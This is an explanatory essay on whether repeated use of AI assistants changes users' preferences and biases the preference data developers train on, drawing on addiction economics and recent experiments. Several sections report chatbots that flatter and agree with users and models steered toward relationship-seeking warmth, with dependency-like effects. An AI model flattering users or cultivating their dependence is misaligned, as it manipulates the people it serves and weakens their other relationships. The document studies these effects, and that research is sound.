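Liking is the pleasure an experience gives, and wanting is the drive to seek or continue it. Berridge and Robinson (2016), in *Liking, Wanting and the Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction*, argue that the brain produces the two separately. They attribute wanting to a large and robust set of systems that includes mesolimbic dopamine, and liking to smaller, more fragile systems that don't depend on dopamine. In their theory of addiction, drugs make the wanting system more sensitive, so an addict can crave a drug intensely without enjoying it more. According to Berridge Lab's *Neuroscience of Liking and Wanting*, this sensitised wanting lasts for months or years.

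For the email writer, the theory would start from a cue followed by a reward, such as a full inbox followed by a finished reply. Over time the cue draws her to the assistant more strongly, while her enjoyment of the drafts stays flat or falls. If the developer asks how much she enjoyed a draft, she gives it a middling rating, but his usage counts show that she opens the assistant more each month. Her choice between drafts A and B could reflect either her enjoyment or the pull of the familiar format.

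The biological theory is about drugs, and we would need separate evidence to show that an assistant's email drafts sensitise users. The distinction between wanting and liking is useful even without the biology, because people can return to an assistant more often without enjoying it more. Researchers have begun to measure the two separately in people who use assistants.

### Lost skills and lost alternatives

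An assistant can become more valuable to someone because she has become worse at doing without it. Suppose in her first week the email writer would rate a reply she wrote herself at 6 and an assisted reply at 7, so the assistant is worth one point to her. Six months later she is out of practice, so her own replies take longer and come out worse, and she would rate one at 4. She would still rate an assisted reply at 7, so the assistant is now worth three points to her, although it hasn't improved.

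Changes in her surroundings can have the same effect. The colleague who used to look over her difficult emails may have lost the habit, and the office may have stopped updating its templates. These changes would make the assistant more valuable to her even if her wants stayed the same. If she also comes to care less about those alternatives because they are out of reach, she has what philosophers call an adaptive preference.

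She would rate the assistant as a whole highly and say, truthfully, that she couldn't manage without it. Her dependence would affect her choice between the two drafts less directly, since the assistant wrote both. She might pick A because it is ready to send, whereas she would have to work out the new dates and add them to B herself. The evidence on skill loss is thin, and the doctoral student whose statistical programming faded is only one case.

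### Two economic models

Economists have tried to fit many such histories into a single model. In the model that Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, set out, a person's utility at a given time depends on her current consumption of a good, *c*, on her consumption of everything else, and on a stock, *S*, that sums up her past consumption of the good. They work in continuous time. In monthly steps, and leaving out any money she spends on speeding up or slowing down the change, the stock follows

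$$S_{t+1} = (1-\delta)\,S_t + c_t$$

where δ is the share of the stock that fades each month.

Suppose the email writer starts with no stock, uses one unit of the assistant a month, and loses a quarter of her stock each month. After six months her stock is 3.29, approaching a ceiling of 4. If she then stops for a month, it falls to 2.47. If the habit term *h* is proportional to the stock and equals 1 after six months, her chance of picking draft A falls from 73% to 68% after the month off. To detect a drop that small reliably, a researcher would need more than a thousand comparisons before the break and as many after it. A few dozen comparisons after a month off would probably miss the drop, and a developer might wrongly conclude that her preference for draft A had never depended on use.

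Becker and Murphy call a good addictive for a person if consuming more of it now leads her to consume more later, an effect they call reinforcement. By this definition, people can be addicted to jogging or religion. Harmful addictions also involve tolerance, meaning that the same amount of consumption gives less satisfaction to someone who has consumed more in the past. The consumers in their model foresee these effects and add the future harm from a harmful good to its price when deciding how much to consume today.

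Stigler and Becker's earlier model explains the change by skill. They assume that tastes don't change over time and hardly differ between people. Their example is Alfred Marshall's remark that the more good music someone hears, the stronger her taste for it becomes. They reply that she wants music appreciation, which she produces from listening time and "consumption capital", her skill and experience as a listener. Listening builds this capital, so an hour at a concert yields more appreciation than it used to, and she listens more as a result. On this account, the email writer always wanted effective correspondence and has learned to get more of it from the assistant. She now knows which details to put in a prompt and where to look for the dates in draft A.

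#### Why choices can't tell them apart

The two models can be the same formula with different labels. Let *M* be the amount of effective correspondence she produces, and let it equal her skill *S* multiplied by the number of drafts she uses, *c*. If her utility from correspondence is 2√*M*, then

$$2\sqrt{M} = 2\sqrt{S\,c}$$

Stigler and Becker would read the left-hand side as a constant taste for *M*. Becker and Murphy could start from the right-hand side, where utility depends on current use and a stock. In both cases, the benefit of an extra draft rises with *S*, so she uses the assistant more as *S* grows. Stigler and Becker themselves note that one could describe the music lover's history as a rise in the marginal utility of listening time, with tastes unchanged.

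It is harder to tell how use has affected her welfare, because choices and preference judgements only compare the options available at the time. In the earlier example, she rated her own reply 6 and an assisted one 7. After six months, the ratings might be 6 and 9 if use has built skill, or 2 and 5 if it has produced tolerance and dependence. The assistant is worth three points to her in both cases, and she chooses it equally often, but she is two points better off than when she started in the first case and two points worse off in the second.

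Both models keep the underlying utility function fixed, and Becker and Murphy build on the earlier paper. Stigler and Becker also cover harmful cases, so the models don't divide neatly into an optimistic one and a pessimistic one. In Stigler and Becker's account, heroin users use up "euphoric capital" as they produce euphoria, so they may take more heroin while getting less euphoria from it. The effect on welfare depends on whether the stock raises or lowers the person's utility at a given level of use, and someone who has only the email writer's recent choices has to assume which it does.

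A person who expects use to harm her later should hold back now, so her early behaviour can reveal what she expected. *Is Addiction "Rational"?* studied cigarette tax increases that American states had enacted but not yet brought into effect, and found that consumption drops in response to the announcement. An employer could run a comparable test by announcing that it will withdraw the assistant in three months. If users immediately started writing more of their own emails, this would show that they expect using the assistant now to make losing it harder.

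The same paper explains that in Becker and Murphy's model, governments should regulate addictive goods only because of harm to other people, since the consumer has already weighed the harm to herself. That is hard to believe of the email writer, whose employer installed the assistant and who could hardly have guessed in her first week what it would do to her writing. Even if a smoker foresees a tax, that doesn't prove she can stick to her own plans. The skill account has a similar weakness, because Stigler and Becker's treatment of advertising allows consumers' knowledge to be "real or fancied". The email writer could believe that closing offers improve her correspondence when they only lengthen it.

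### What would happen next

Suppose her employer takes the assistant away for a month, replaces it with a different one, or shows her which of last quarter's emails led to confusion and which got a quick answer. The explanations make different predictions for each case.

The month away would reduce her exposure to the assistant's style but not end it, because she would still read emails her colleagues wrote with its help. The new assistant could help distinguish a taste for the old one's style from a dependence on assistants in general, because someone who has lost the skill of writing emails needs an assistant, but not that particular one.

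Studies of other behaviour provide related evidence on the effect of learning how the drafts turned out. Wood and Neal cite a synthesis of 47 studies in which persuasion and other interventions had succeeded in changing people's goals. Behaviour then changed by only 0.22 standard deviations for actions that people could perform often and in a stable setting, such as wearing a seat belt, compared with 0.74 for actions that don't easily become habits, such as enrolling in a course. Information can have larger effects over a longer period. Becker and Murphy cite an estimate that cigarette consumption per person had fallen by 34% by 11 years after the US Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking. Some of that fall would have come from people who never started smoking, so it is a poor guide to what someone who has used an assistant for six months will do next week.

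The table shows what each explanation predicts for someone who now prefers draft A. These predictions are inferences from theories that researchers developed largely for other subjects, including popcorn, drugs and music.

| Explanation | After a month without the assistant | After a switch to a different assistant | After she learns how the drafts turned out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | She still prefers A, perhaps slightly less | She prefers the old style at first, then warms to the new one, fastest in the early days | A still reads better to her, even if she decides to send B |
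| Habit | Her opinion of the drafts need not change, and her old routine resumes at the same desk | The routine carries over if the new assistant opens in the same place, and breaks if it doesn't | She may say she prefers B but keep sending A |
| Pull of the current option | Writing her own emails becomes the reference point, so she leans towards B | The new assistant's style becomes the reference point, perhaps within days | She moves to B only if its advantages clearly outweigh what she gives up |
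| Wanting without liking | The sight of a full inbox still draws her to the assistant, while her enjoyment of a draft stays the same | She keeps returning to the old assistant even if she enjoys the new one as much | Her ratings change more than her visits do |
| Lost skills or alternatives | Practice restores some skill, and she values the assistant less | She is content if the new assistant does the same work | She relearns what makes an email work and relies less on finished drafts |
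| Habit stock (Becker and Murphy) | Her preference for A weakens by an amount that depends on δ | The old stock fades while a new one builds, unless the styles are alike | She cuts back if she now expects use to harm her, although the existing stock still pulls her towards A |
| Skill with constant tastes (Stigler and Becker) | Her preference for A weakens only as far as her skill fades | She prefers the old assistant until she has learned to use the new one | She changes her choice promptly if she was wrong about which drafts work |

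## Experiments that vary how people use an assistant

Researchers can randomly assign similar people to different assistants and later ask them what they want. Unlike a survey of current users, this can separate changes in people's preferences from selection in who keeps using an assistant. Since late 2025, several teams have published such experiments, lasting from five minutes to four weeks. They mostly test whether using an assistant changes preferences. Most of the conversations were about personal matters, not work such as email.

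### A month with warm and cold models

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes the most detailed of these experiments, which varied how strongly a model wrote as if it were seeking a relationship with the user. A warm model jokes, mentions feelings and experiences, and shows interest in the user's life, while a cold one is formal and distant.

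Instructing a model to be warm would have been easy but unreliable, since a user can ask it to stop. Kirk and colleagues changed the model's internal computation instead. They used Llama 3.1, an open model that processes text in a series of layers. Each layer turns every word or part of a word into a long list of numbers, its activations. The team assembled thousands of pairs of answers, one warm and one cold, and trained a single list of numbers, the steering vector *v*. Adding it to the activations at layer 31 made the warm answers more likely, and subtracting it made the cold answers more likely. The training method adapts direct preference optimisation, but it adjusts only *v* and leaves the rest of the model alone. In the experiment, the model's activations *a* became

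$$a' = a + \lambda v$$

where λ sets the strength. Each participant talked to one of five versions, with λ at −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, and 0 is the ordinary model. In tests where simulated users asked for a change of manner halfway through a conversation, steered models moved by less than a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale of warmth. Models that had only written instructions moved by about four points.

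Steering the model to be warmer also made it more sycophantic, meaning readier to flatter and agree, so some of the effects below could come from sycophancy rather than warmth.

The 2,028 participants, all UK adults, talked to their version of the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Kirk and colleagues also randomised whether people discussed their emotional lives or UK policy, and whether the model could draw on earlier conversations. After each conversation, participants rated from 0 to 100 how likeable, engaging and helpful they found the model.

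After the first conversation, people rated warm models 11 points more engaging than cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap had narrowed to 4 points. Ratings of warm models fell by 0.17 points a session, which looks like habituation, while ratings of cold models rose by 0.19. So slightly more than half of the narrowing came from people finding the cold models more engaging as they got used to them, as Zajonc's work on familiarity would predict. About 91% of those who started the conversations reached the final session, and dropout rates were similar across versions, so dropout can explain little of the narrowing.

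However, people found warm and cold models about equally helpful, and that did not change significantly over the month. But people who talked about their emotions came to find the model less helpful than people who talked about policy did.

Measures of wanting rose while engagement fell. Each week participants rated their agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Agreement rose by an average of 1.9 points a week, and the gap between users of the warmest and coldest versions widened by about 1.2 points a week. At the end of the month, people who had used warm models rated themselves 5.8 points more likely to seek AI companionship than people who had used cold ones, after adjusting for their answers at the start.

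Sadness rose mostly in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access. They may have grown attached over the month, or they may have been reacting to losing something they had, as people do with many default options. The second explanation fits the result for future companionship less well, because that result concerns AI companions in general.

#### The 23% whose wanting rose as their liking fell

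Kirk and colleagues also estimated how each person's liking and wanting changed over time, using ratings of likeability and engagement to measure liking and the sadness question to measure wanting. Both rose for 45.2% of people, both fell for 18.1%, and liking rose while wanting fell for 13.8%. The remaining 23.0% came to want the model more while liking it less, which the researchers call a signal of dependency.

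That figure covers all five versions, including the cold ones, and depends on whether each trend went up or down, not on how far. A person whose liking fell by a point over the month counts the same as one who came to find the model tiresome. The figures also imply that wanting rose for 68% of people and liking fell for 41%. If the two had been unrelated, about 28% of people would have shown both. The actual share was lower, so people who came to like the model more also tended to want it more.

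Comparing the randomised groups gives better evidence that warmth separates liking from wanting. For every 23 people who used a warm model instead of a cold one, about one more showed the pattern. It was about one more for every 11 when people who had emotional conversations with warm models were compared with people who had political conversations with cold ones. These effects are modest, but they could involve many people because a popular assistant has hundreds of millions of users.

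#### One conversation or twenty

To test whether repeated use mattered, Kirk and colleagues had a second group of 1,506 people use one of the same five versions for a single session. Most of them answered further questions about a month later. At the end of each study, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the model or finish at once. Pay was fixed, so anyone who said goodbye did so on unpaid time. In the month-long study, 44% said goodbye, and the odds of doing so were about twice those in the single-session group.

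The month of use may not be what doubled the odds, because people were not randomly assigned to the two studies, even though both groups came from the same pool of volunteers. People willing to talk to a chatbot every weekday for a month may already be more sociable towards chatbots, or more conscientious. Within each study, participants were randomly assigned to a version, so those comparisons are causal. A single conversation with a warm model made no detectable difference to people's interest in AI companionship a month later, whereas a month of such conversations did. This suggests that repetition matters, but the people in the two studies may also have responded differently to warmth.

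### Choosing an AI again

In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), Shi, Fang and colleagues looked for path dependence, the influence of earlier experiences or choices on later ones. In two of their experiments, participants recalled a recent emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or another participant. The researchers then assigned them partners, largely at random, for a five-minute conversation. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other. Human and AI listeners had matching instructions to be supportive.

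Afterwards, participants said whether they would choose an AI or a human stranger next time. Of those who had talked to an AI, 70.1% chose an AI, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. The difference appeared both among people who had originally asked for an AI and among those who had asked for a human.

Most of the net change came from people who had just talked to a human, not from those who had spent five minutes with an AI. The share asking for an AI fell from 62% to 45.5% in the group that talked to a human, and rose by only about 2 points, from 68%, in the group that talked to an AI. The comparison is rough because the questions asked before and after differed slightly, but it is supported by the fact that people found human listeners much less judgemental than they had expected. Shi and colleagues emphasise that talking to an AI leads people to choose one again, but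 their results show at least as much about what people learn from talking to a stranger.

The experiments also provide evidence for selection. People who asked for an AI and got one rated the conversation higher than both groups that talked to a human. People who asked for a human but got an AI mostly rated it no higher than those groups did, although they were more satisfied. A language model scored the AI's messages as equally empathetic whether or not the person had wanted an AI. A developer who collects ratings only from people who chose to open the assistant could therefore get higher scores than the same answers would receive from everyone else, even if using the assistant had not changed anyone's preferences.

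#### Twenty-eight days of ChatGPT

People in these experiments stated their preference minutes after the conversation, so it might not have lasted. Shi and colleagues therefore ran a longer study with OpenAI, in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their own choice. Before and after the 28 days, participants said whom they would want to talk to about personal issues, and could pick both a chatbot and a human.

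| Topics | Would choose a chatbot, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after | Share of conversations classed as emotional support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6%, then 43.2% | 82.6%, then 72.3% | 43.1% |
| Own choice | 24.9%, then 34.4% | 80.5%, then 75.1% | 9.6% |
| Non-personal | 20.2%, then 19.0% | 83.1%, then 81.6% | Close to none |

Shi and colleagues say that preferences shifted only when conversations turned personal. This summary fits the top and bottom rows better than the middle one. People who chose their own topics moved almost as far towards the chatbot as the personal group, although fewer than a tenth of their conversations were about emotional support. A few such conversations may be enough, or people may warm to an assistant more when they can use it as they like.

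The middle row matters most for ordinary users, because nobody tells them what to discuss. The bottom row is closest to the email writer's situation. If she uses the assistant only for work, this study gives little reason to think she will start discussing her personal troubles with it. The study also provides no evidence on whether she will come to like the assistant's bullet points.

In the study, people who shared more problems, or whose chatbot more often validated their feelings, were more likely to choose a chatbot at the end. The researchers didn't assign these behaviours, so people who were already coming to prefer AI may have confided in it more.

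The groups also differed from the start. In the personal group, 31.6% already chose a chatbot, compared with 20.2% in the non-personal group, a large gap for randomly assigned groups. The analysis includes only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled, because the researchers excluded those who missed tasks, used the chatbot too little or left surveys incomplete. Someone who hated discussing her feelings with ChatGPT could have quit in the first week and been left out of the results. The researchers adjusted for people's initial choices, but that can't make up for the missing answers of those who left. And since everybody used ChatGPT, the study can compare different kinds of use but can't show how using it differs from not using it.

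### Flattery, memory and a new chatbot

The warm models in the month-long experiment also flattered people more. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) varied flattery directly in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. In their longest study, 1,364 American adults either discussed personal dilemmas with GPT-4o twelve times over three weeks or had no assigned conversations. One version of the model agreed with the user, another stayed impartial and a third challenged the user's view.

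Each week, participants rated how inclined they were to seek advice from their chatbot and from close friends and family. They still leaned towards friends and family, but by 0.37 points less on a seven-point scale if their chatbot agreed with them than if it was impartial. This small effect appeared early and persisted, so it is better evidence about the kind of assistant than about use building up over time. The group without a chatbot had none to rate, so the study can't show whether three weeks with the impartial version also moved people towards AI.

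The flattered group was also slightly less satisfied with its social life, at 5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale, though its members spent no less time with other people. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people raise their standards for human company when a chatbot makes them feel understood without effort. If so, using the chatbot changed the standard by which people judged something else, which is close to Warde's account of how wants develop. The researchers preregistered this measure as exploratory, so the finding needs to be replicated.

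In a separate study, 500 people tried all three versions in short conversations without knowing which was which, and 54.6% chose to continue with the one that agreed with them. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Participants hadn't spent weeks using an assigned version beforehand, so people can prefer agreement without a long period of assigned use. Some had presumably used assistants before, however, and we don't know what they would have chosen if they hadn't.

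Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) studied personalisation in *Tailored to you*. They asked 992 people to talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes on five consecutive days. The chatbot had summaries of the earlier conversations for one group, a profile drawn from a long questionnaire for another, and neither for the third. Over the five days, people in all three groups came to feel closer to the chatbot and to find it more competent and useful. Personalisation did not significantly change how fast these ratings rose.

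Akbulut and colleagues attribute the rise to repeated exposure. That is plausible, but the experiment randomised personalisation, not exposure. Everyone in the analysis had completed five sessions, so there was no comparison group with less exposure. The topic also changed each day, and some topics may have suited the chatbot better.

Personalisation did affect how comfortable people were asking others for advice. By the end, participants in the questionnaire group were more comfortable asking a subject-matter expert than those with no personalisation. The researchers suggest, but didn't test, that a chatbot working from a large file of facts seems more like a machine and so less like a substitute for a human adviser.

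A smaller study, *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025), surveyed 303 people who already had an AI companion, a chatbot they use for friendship or romance. Of these, 110 then talked to a plain new chatbot once a week for four weeks. At first they saw the new chatbot differently from their companion, but from the third week their view of it moved closer to their view of the companion. People's opinions of their companion also strongly predicted their opinions of the new chatbot.

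If the email writer's employer changed assistants, she might likewise carry her expectations over to the new one within a few weeks. But everyone in the longitudinal study used the same new chatbot, and there was no comparison group without a companion. So we can't tell from the study whether past use taught these people how to relate to a chatbot or whether they would have related to any chatbot that way.

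### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI accidentally ran something like an experiment when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. Users protested, including in posts that Dai and colleagues analysed from Reddit's ChatGPT forum, and OpenAI soon brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. Kirk and colleagues describe reports of distress after outages and changes to AI companions as circumstantial evidence. The GPT-4o protests are the same kind of evidence on a larger scale.

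The loss of GPT-4o is a useful case because users didn't choose when it happened. Someone who cancels a subscription may already have stopped caring about it, but GPT-4o disappeared for people who were still using it every day. Their reaction shows that many wanted something they could no longer have, but not why they wanted it.

We can't tell change from selection by correlating how long people had used GPT-4o with how strongly they protested. If months of conversation created the attachment, someone who had used GPT-4o for a year should have minded more than someone who started in July. But the same pattern would appear if the people who had loved GPT-4o from the start used it longest and protested most.

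People may also dislike losing whatever they currently have. If OpenAI had launched the two models in the opposite order, some of the same users might have campaigned for GPT-5. In the month-long experiment, average sadness across the versions rose, mostly as access was about to end, which fits this explanation. Attachment to GPT-4o's warmth alone would not explain that rise. If people do dislike losing what they have, complaints should fade within weeks as users begin to treat the new model as normal.

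Other explanations involve no change in taste. GPT-5 may have been worse at what these users wanted, in which case their complaints were accurate. The users may also have resented the lack of warning or choice. One angry forum post can also encourage others.

OpenAI could have learned more by withdrawing GPT-4o from randomly chosen accounts in different weeks. It could also have shown users unlabeled answers from GPT-4o and GPT-5. A user who consistently picked GPT-4o's answers would prefer its style. A user who picked GPT-5's answers but still wanted GPT-4o back might be attached to its name, to the memory of earlier conversations or to having a choice. If both users protested the withdrawal, only the first user's protest would reflect a preference for how GPT-4o writes.

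### Why the direction of the bias depends on the question

In the email example, past use made the assistant's style more appealing, so the habit term *h* was positive. The engagement ratings suggest that *h* can be negative for warmth. Suppose that every ten points of engagement were worth one unit in the Bradley–Terry formula. The 11-point lead after one conversation would then be 1.1 units, and newcomers would choose a warm answer over a cold one 75% of the time. The 4-point lead after twenty conversations would be 0.4 units, and users would choose the warm answer 60% of the time, so *h* would be −0.7. A developer who trained on newcomers' choices would overestimate how much regular users enjoy warmth, a warning Kirk and colleagues draw from their results.

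When asked which model they would miss, regular users favour the warm models more than newcomers do. A developer who adjusted regular users' answers to match newcomers' would therefore have to raise warmth's score for enjoyment but lower it for attachment, even though the same people answered both questions in the same month.

Liking fell and wanting rose with warm models in one experiment, but this pattern doesn't hold for assistant use in general. Across all model versions in that experiment, liking rose for 59% of participants, and other studies found different patterns. The last column of the table separates effects that randomisation supports from changes that could have other causes.

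| What researchers asked | What happened with repeated use | Does random assignment support it? |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging is the AI? (Kirk and colleagues) | The lead of warm models over cold ones shrank | Yes |
| How helpful is the AI? (Kirk and colleagues) | Warm and cold models stayed about level | Yes |
| Are you sad that the conversations are over? (Kirk and colleagues) | Sadness rose on average, and faster with warmer models | Only for the faster rise |
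| Does the AI understand you? (Kirk and colleagues) | Agreement fell on average, and faster with warmer models | Only for the faster fall |
| Does the AI understand you? (Ibrahim and colleagues) | Agreement rose for the impartial version, and faster for the one that agreed with users | Only for the faster rise |
| How close, competent and useful is the AI? (Akbulut and colleagues) | Ratings rose in every group | No |
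| Would you talk to a chatbot about personal issues? (Shi and colleagues) | More people said yes after personal or free conversation | Yes, compared with non-personal conversation |

The two rows on feeling understood contradict each other. Ibrahim and colleagues chose dilemmas in which the user was considering something unwise, which gave an agreeable chatbot more opportunity than usual to make people feel understood. Half the people in the other experiment debated policy with a smaller model. The difference in topic, model or question wording could explain the conflicting results. Until someone repeats one study with the other's materials, a developer can't assume that people feel more understood, or less, as they use an assistant.

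Neither wanting nor enjoyment clearly measures what people really want. Wanting is a plausible measure because it concerns what people would go on doing. But Kirk and colleagues found no detectable improvement in people's emotional health or social connection after a month with warm models, so the increase in wanting didn't reflect a benefit on those measures. People also found the warm models less engaging over time but no less helpful, so falling engagement may only mean that the novelty had gone. A developer therefore has to decide what a score is for before deciding which way exposure has biased it.

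### From conversation partners to drafts

None of these experiments randomised how much people used an assistant and then compared what they wanted. The month-long and single-session groups were in separate studies, and the 28-day study had no group without ChatGPT. The study of flattery did have a group without AI, but those people couldn't answer the question about their chatbot. The evidence that the kind of use changes preferences is therefore much stronger than the evidence on whether the amount does.

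The experiments also measured something different from what developers usually train on, which is a choice between two responses from the same assistant. Participants rated whole conversations, or chose between an AI and a human. A rating of a whole conversation also reflects the company, the subject and the person's mood beforehand. The email writer chooses between two drafts in a few seconds, and her choice depends on details such as bullet points and closing offers. Her liking for bullet points could change independently of her desire to confide in a chatbot or have its company.

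None of the teams trained a new model on their participants' answers, so the studies don't test amplification. Kirk and colleagues found that people who were sadder about losing the AI were also more interested in future AI companionship. They suggest that demand could reinforce itself, but the finding is only a correlation between two of the users' answers.

Two teams came close to measuring whether using an assistant changes which answers people prefer. Before their main experiment, Kirk and colleagues had a separate group of 297 people judge versions of the model, partly by ranking four of them side by side in a live conversation. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people choose among three unlabelled versions, and had 1,364 different people either use a chatbot or go without one for three weeks. If those 1,364 people had also chosen among the unlabelled versions before and after the three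 weeks, the study would have shown whether using an agreeable chatbot for that long makes people more likely to pick agreeable answers.

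## Judgements made up at the moment of asking

Most of the explanations so far assume that the email writer already prefers draft A or draft B before the developer asks. If she forms her judgement only when asked, she had no settled preference that six months of use could have changed.

Psychologists call a preference formed this way a constructed preference. Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, reviewed two decades of research suggesting that people often construct preferences while answering instead of recalling ones they already had. The main evidence is that people rank the same options differently depending on how researchers ask, even when the ways of asking should be equivalent. Standard theories of choice assume that equivalent ways of asking produce the same ranking, which is called procedure invariance.

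The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff put the sceptical question "Is there anything in there?" in the title of a 1991 paper on measuring values. He thought the answer depended on the topic. People tend to have worked-out views on familiar matters whose consequences they have lived with, but on unfamiliar ones they may have only general values from which they must derive an answer on the spot.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

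In the classic demonstration, *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) asked people to choose one bet from each of several pairs, and later to put a price on each bet separately. One bet in each pair offered a better chance of winning and the other a bigger prize. People who chose the bet with the better chance often put a higher price on the other one.

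Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed one student about his answers. Bet A gave him an 11 in 36 chance of winning 1,600 points; otherwise he lost 150. Bet B gave him a 35 in 36 chance of winning 400 points; otherwise he lost 100. The bets are worth almost the same on average, 385 points for A and 386 for B. He chose B all three times he was asked to choose between them. But when he bid for the bets separately, he offered 500, 650 and 550 points for A, and 400 each time for B.

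If he had acted on all of these answers, a trader could have sold him A for 550 points, swapped it for B, which he preferred, and bought B back for 400. He would have ended up with no bet and 150 fewer points.

Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting down for the odds and the possible loss. A choice between two bets has no such starting point, so the size of the prize matters less. The student's bids fit this account, since he bid more than the average payout every time and his price for B was the most that B could pay. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, a later study in Las Vegas, the same researchers found reversals even for bets that lose money on average.

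People could likewise choose one chatbot answer but rate another higher. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how well such methods agree in *PRISM-X*. They invited back 530 people who had contributed to PRISM, a public dataset from 2023 in which 1,500 people described what they wanted from AI and rated answers from 21 models. Each person talked to four models side by side, rated them from 0 to 100 and ranked them. The top-rated model was also the top-ranked one in 68.8% of trials, compared with 25% if people had picked at random. Agreement between what people said they preferred and what they did, such as which model they wrote to first, was only about 30–39%. The method therefore affects which model people appear to prefer, but the ratings and rankings agree too often for people to have been inventing each judgement from nothing.

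### Explaining a choice one didn't make

In 2005, psychologists showed people pairs of faces, asked which was more attractive, and then secretly handed them the other photograph. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and went on to explain why they had chosen a face they had rejected. This is known as choice blindness. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested for it in the kind of task that produces training data.

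Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. After half of these choices, a new page showed them an answer and asked them to justify picking it. Four times per person, the page showed the answer they had rejected, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one." Participants objected to 9% of these 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 never objected.

Some participants justified the swapped answer by its content. One had picked an answer that traced Lucifer's title "the morning star" to Venus. The next page instead showed the rejected answer, which wrongly calls Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate". Other participants gave reasons that fitted the answer they had chosen, so they seem to have remembered something about it. A third group wrote praise so vague that it could apply to either answer.

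The 91% figure probably overstates how many swaps people failed to notice. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the participant wrote that the answer was not the one they had chosen, and a paid worker may not bother to challenge the website. Nine participants who had never objected later described the swaps in a questionnaire. Many of the pairs also seem to have been hard to choose between, because participants agreed with the dataset's original labels only 56% of the time.

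More importantly, someone can miss a swap and still have a stable preference. The email writer might pick draft A every time, yet if the next page showed her draft B, she might assume she had picked it and praise it. Wu didn't test this by asking people to judge the same pairs again. The experiment therefore gives good reason to distrust people's explanations of their choices, but less reason to distrust the choices themselves.

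#### What unstable labels do to a reward model

Wu also trained reward models on unreliable labels, using a public Anthropic dataset of 160,800 comparisons rather than the 50 workers' answers. Wu reversed a random share of the dataset's labels. Reversing 10% lowered the smaller model's accuracy on held-out comparisons by only 0.9 percentage points. The average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers shrank much faster. It halved when Wu reversed about 16% of the labels for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one.

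Under the Bradley–Terry formula, random label errors can shrink the score difference between two drafts without changing which one scores higher. If people would choose draft A 73% of the time and 10% of their labels are reversed at random, A wins 68% of recorded comparisons, and the fitted score difference falls from 1 to 0.78. An accuracy test that checks only which draft scores higher would miss this change.

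The damage depended on which labels Wu reversed. When Wu reversed the 30% of comparisons with the smallest score gaps, the smaller model disagreed with a cleanly trained one on 40% of test pairs. Reversing the 30% with the largest gaps produced disagreement on 23%, and reversing half of all labels at random produced 44%. If people make up their judgements mainly when two answers are close, their errors will fall on the comparisons where wrong labels do the most damage.

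But the 91% isn't an estimate of how many labels are wrong, because a developer would record the label before the swap and the participant's original choice would enter training unchanged. To find out how many labels are unstable, a researcher has to ask the same people the same questions again.

### Asking the same people again

In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for people who had in effect been asked twice. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback. They distinguish genuine preferences from constructed ones, from errors such as misreading the task, and from non-attitudes, survey researchers' term for answers from people who have no opinion.

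Researchers found 683 cases in PRISM in which one person rated two nearly identical exchanges. In a fifth of these, the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. The researchers classified 44 of the inconsistent cases in which the prompt and answer were identical, and judged 25 to be non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, four errors and one a genuine preference that had yet to settle. One participant scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 at different times. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

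These labels depend heavily on the subject. Every inconsistent rating of generic content counted as a non-attitude, so the split may reflect what people were rating more than how they reached their scores. People in PRISM also rated opening answers alongside other models' answers, so a plain greeting may deserve 100 next to three failures and much less next to three good replies.

Ghafouri and colleagues analysed PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI were. When two requests meant the same thing in different words, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 in one wording and 0 in another. Removing the more inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests.

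The more consistent half of raters rated requests as 13 points more harmful on average. This difference would not be expected if the inconsistent raters were only making random errors around the same opinions as everyone else. Part of it could come from the scale, since a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing the inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model. Age, politics and other personal traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer couldn't easily screen for it when hiring.

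#### Kidneys over two weeks

PRISM and PluriHarms contain repeats mostly by accident, but *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) included them by design. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each patient had eight listed features, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Participants judged 60 pairs in each session. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session, with the order of patients and features shuffled. The analysis covers 404 people who completed at least three sessions over up to two weeks.

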